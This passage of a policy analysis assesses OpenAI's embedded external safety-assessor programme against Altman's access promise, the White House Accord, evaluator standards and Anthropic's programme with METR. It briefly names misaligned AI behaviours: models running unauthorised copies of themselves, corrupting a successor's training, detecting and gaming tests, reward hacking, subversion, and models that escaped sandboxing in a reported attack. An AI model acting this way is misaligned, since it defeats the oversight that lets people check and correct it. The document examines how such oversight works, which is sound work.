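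The same rule would suit embedded assessors, because a resignation would be one of the few signals that OpenAI could not redact. An assessor would also need protection against being sued for giving its reasons. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for reasonable safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding arrangements that let evaluators reach unflattering conclusions without fear of losing their funding. Transluce's published terms include no protection against lawsuits, so before publicly resigning in protest it would have to consider whether it could afford to defend itself in court.

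## How the terms compare with Altman's promise, published standards and Anthropic's programme

OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised in September. They are much closer to the company's agreement with the White House, mainly because the White House asked for less. OpenAI cites that agreement when it explains the programme, while its critics cite Altman's promise.

### Altman's promise

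According to NPR, Altman promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Mowshowitz describes this as a response to Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access and treats the two promises as the same. "Employee-like" is slightly weaker, because it allows some differences from a real employee's access, such as a ban on taking data off the premises. Transluce wrote that its access was comparable to neither, so by its account OpenAI fell short of even the weaker promise.

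OpenAI told NPR that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time, which is close to an admission that the assessors do not yet have what Altman described. The remaining dispute is over whether OpenAI still means to keep the promise. Korbak thinks the company promised too much and is quietly dropping the commitment. Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating, but hopes this is wrong and that the pilot will lead to something better.

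Mowshowitz's main evidence for a retreat is that OpenAI's announcement credits the White House Accord and leaves out Altman's pledge. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because companies like to cite their agreements with governments, and whoever wrote the announcement may have wanted to avoid an unflattering comparison. Still, if OpenAI regarded the pilot as the first step towards employee-like access, it would have lost nothing by saying so and would have answered most of its critics.

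The best evidence on the other side is Transluce's agreement with OpenAI to follow up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access. But the follow-up is meant to be a more complete assessment of the pilot's subject, OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Transluce could see every one of those evaluations and still have far less access than an employee, who can ask a colleague in another team what went wrong last month. Mowshowitz also saw an "excellent sign" in OpenAI's later decision to publish data on how well its successive models predict text. That decision shows some willingness to be open, but OpenAI chose the data itself, so it is weak evidence of how much outsiders will be allowed to choose.

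On 29 September, Apollo Research argued that meaningful external testing requires "employee-equivalent access". Seven weeks later, it announced a pilot with "scoped rules of access". By its own September standard, Apollo had not yet obtained the access it needed for meaningful testing.

Apollo Research gave three reasons why testing a model just before release is not enough:

- Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. A misaligned model might start running copies of itself without permission, or try to corrupt the training of its successor.
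- Many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it and how staff respond to worrying behaviour.
- Models may recognise that they are in a test and behave differently because of it.

OpenAI's terms deal best with the last of these problems, because an assessor who can read raw chains of thought has a fair chance of noticing that a model had detected that it was being tested. Apollo is also supposed to examine internal use, although it is in dispute with OpenAI over how much it will see. The terms are weakest on procedures, because finding out how staff responded to a warning usually means asking them or reading what they wrote at the time.

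Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about model cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack and went unheeded. The newspaper had seen leaked company emails in which executives called for faster testing of models. An employee on the right team might well have received those emails, but an assessor under the November terms would have had trouble establishing the same facts. The published descriptions of access do not include email, and Apollo cannot publish a staff member's account unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo has its own proof.

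OpenAI could have settled much of the argument in November by listing which parts of an employee's access it would withhold and why. It has decent reasons for some of the limits, including the one on Slack. Altman may have made the promise before anyone had worked out what it involved. If so, OpenAI should say that it has changed the promise, so that the public does not keep believing outsiders have access they lack.

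### The White House Accord

OpenAI says the programme fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). President Trump and leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September, with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signing for the company. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that each company should set up:

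1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
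4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal and external auditors and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The embedded assessors belong mainly to the third layer. Apollo, METR and Transluce will all test alignment controls, so OpenAI's claim is true for alignment. But none of the four published assignments covers controls on biological or chemical risks, or the security restrictions meant to stop models from breaking into other people's systems, both of which the accord mentions. Either OpenAI has other auditors in mind for those controls or the programme fulfils only part of the third layer.

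OpenAI does better on the fourth layer, at least for Transluce, whose complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee has some ties to the company it oversees, but it is recognisably the kind of body the accord describes.

Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's claim to have met its commitments "plausibly true". The claim could hardly be plainly false, because the accord is only two pages long, including a page of signatures, and leaves a great deal open. The accord calls for an "independent external auditor", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A company could reasonably use that phrase for an auditor whose staff it has approved, since businesses routinely choose their own financial auditors and still call them independent. Complying with the accord therefore doesn't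 answer the critics, who want a stricter kind of independence.

There is also no one to decide whether a company has complied. Duball notes that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text does allow that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, one of the signatories, told reporters after the meeting that the accord was "a start".

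The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the six companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
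| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to check. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI should end around mid-January. If OpenAI waits until the deadline to adopt its minimum standards, Transluce will be able to say whether the evaluations it saw worked well, but not whether they met OpenAI's own standards.

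The deadline for hiring an auditor may change nothing at OpenAI. If the company counts the embedded assessors as auditors, it met the deadline six weeks early. If it also hires someone else, the obvious job for them would be to audit the security, biological and chemical controls that the November assignments don't cover.

### OpenAI's own September principles

In the OpenAI document that Constantin reported on 22 September, Lama Ahmad wrote that access should let assessors "challenge our assumptions, identify risks we may have missed, and reach their own conclusions". This is a good description of what independent assessors are for, and it sets a higher standard than the accord does.

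The document defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that can be tested against evidence. The claim should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits.

The claims OpenAI published for Apollo do not fit this definition well. For example, "Training did not incentivize subversion" does not specify the model or the stages of training. Under OpenAI's definition, the claim might instead be that reinforcement learning on a named model, between two named checkpoints, did not reward subversion. The full agreement may be more precise than the announcement. But if the two sides had published claims in that form, they could hardly have argued in December over whether Apollo's assessment covered one part of one model's training, because anyone could have looked it up.

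Two of OpenAI's four areas for assessment are directly relevant to the November assignments. One is the independent review of safety cases, from training through to public release. OpenAI expected several assessors to take different parts of this according to their expertise, which helps to explain why the four assignments overlap so little. It wanted them to ask whether training methods encourage deception, reward hacking or getting round restrictions, and both Apollo and METR are working on versions of that question. It also wanted them to ask whether the responsible team had followed the conditions in a safety case, which is much harder to answer with limits on interviews because it concerns what people did.

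The other area is the safeguards around a model. OpenAI wanted assessors to test whether these withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, and whether they stop a model from giving people dangerous help with cyberattacks or biology. The assessors would do this with "grey box" access, meaning partial knowledge of how a system works inside. OpenAI also asked for realistic tests of how AI agents interact with access controls and with sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed environment.

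The November assignments include hardly any of this second area. Some of it doesn't require embedding, and OpenAI may be using other testers for jailbreaks. The omission of access controls and sandboxing is more worrying, because the models that attacked Hugging Face had got round such restrictions. OpenAI had put the subject on its own list eight weeks earlier, so it knew to look there, though it could argue that November was only the first phase.

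The document's protections for companies, time to fix problems and the right to request redactions, both made it into the November programme.

### AEF-1 and the claim that no standards exist

OpenAI told NPR on 18 November that there were no standards for embedded evaluations. Five days earlier, Transluce had said it would use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators, so at least one standard was already in use within the programme.

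OpenAI can fairly reply that AEF-1 is a standard for outside evaluation in general. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for months, raise further questions, such as whether they may read internal messages or speak to any employee they meet. The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes AEF-1, has also set out conditions for embedded evaluators in its open letter, and GovAI made detailed recommendations in September. The table compares the terms that OpenAI and the assessors have published with conditions from AEF-1, the open letter and GovAI's recommendations.

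| Condition | Where it comes from | What the published terms provide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators report the conditions they worked under | AEF-1 | Transluce and Apollo may both do this | Met |
| Evaluators disclose whether anyone on the team also works for the company | AEF-1 | OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures; Transluce excludes such people | Met by Transluce, unclear for the others |
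| Evaluators have no other significant business with the company | Forum's letter | Transluce does no paid evaluations; Goodfire's role resembles contract work | Met by Transluce, doubtful for Goodfire |
| Evaluators can reach unflattering conclusions without fear for their funding | Forum's letter | Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI | Met by Transluce, unclear for the others |
| Redactions are temporary and protect only critical interests | Forum's letter | OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove any "non-public information" | Missed |
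| Evaluators have safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits | Forum's letter | Transluce mentions none | Unclear |
| The company grants requests for access unless it has a specific reason to refuse | GovAI | OpenAI decides, with no published duty to give reasons | Missed |
| Assessment is continuous, or periodic until that is feasible | GovAI | Fixed pilots, with some follow-up planned | Partly met |
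| Assessment covers monitoring, security controls and alignment | GovAI | Alignment and some monitoring | Partly met |

Transluce meets the conditions on money and employment largely through its own policies. Only OpenAI could meet the conditions that the programme misses, because they would limit the company's control over evidence, so choosing different assessors would not fix the problem.

OpenAI's statement is therefore defensible if "standards" means rules that the industry has accepted and that someone checks. None of these three documents has that status, and the Forum's letter is partly a list of demands by people who would benefit from them. But the statement is a weak explanation for the restrictions, because OpenAI was negotiating with Transluce and METR, whose staff were among the letter's signatories, and could easily have found out what evaluators considered a reasonable minimum.

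### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic made its pledge before OpenAI did, and in slightly stronger words. Its outside access has also produced more results so far, although some of the work began before the pledge. A METR employee had already spent three weeks in March testing the company's monitoring. METR has since published two more assessments of Anthropic, in October and November.

METR's October assessment reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident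 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

This result is useful to the public. METR's agreement with Anthropic is reassuring by itself, but METR's reasons suggest that the reassurance won't last as the models improve. A company that could veto unfavourable conclusions would probably have wanted those reasons removed.

Anthropic did withhold some evidence from the public. METR disclosed that it saw examples left out of the public version of the report, and that they led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers cannot check the examples, but they know that the missing evidence makes the monitoring look worse, which is far more helpful than knowing only that something was removed. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions should allow it to make a similar disclosure about OpenAI. Transluce could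 probably do so for released models, but the ban on publishing results about internal-only models might prevent it from doing so for those models, where the disclosure would matter most.

METR's November assessment examined how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models. According to NPR, it raised concern about how close the leading companies are to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more powerful AI without people doing the work. Some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation. None of OpenAI's four assignments covers the same question about OpenAI, where it matters just as much.

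The November assessment counts only partly as self-criticism by Anthropic, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and some investors would be pleased to learn that its AI greatly speeds up its research. The October review is better evidence that Anthropic lets outsiders publish unwelcome findings, because it found weak monitoring, which would not attract investors.

Anthropic's record on staffing is less impressive. A METR evaluator worked on the November assessment while discussing a job with Anthropic, which a strict cool-off rule would have prevented. OpenAI lists cool-off periods among its protocols, so it may prove stricter than Anthropic here, depending on how long the periods last and whom they cover.

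The comparison between the two companies is less clear on interviews. METR's published conclusions show that it saw important non-public evidence at Anthropic, but not that it was free to question any employee. Anthropic's promise of employee-level access should be held to the same standard as Altman's, and two critical reports do not prove that Anthropic has met it.

OpenAI has also let METR publish bad news, in the August report on the Hugging Face attack. The embedded assessors had barely started by early December, so comparing their output with METR's work at Anthropic would be unfair to OpenAI. The October review still gives them a specific goal. If Apollo concludes that the risk of subversion is low, it should also say whether that is because OpenAI's training and monitoring are effective or only because the models are not yet capable enough to do much damage.
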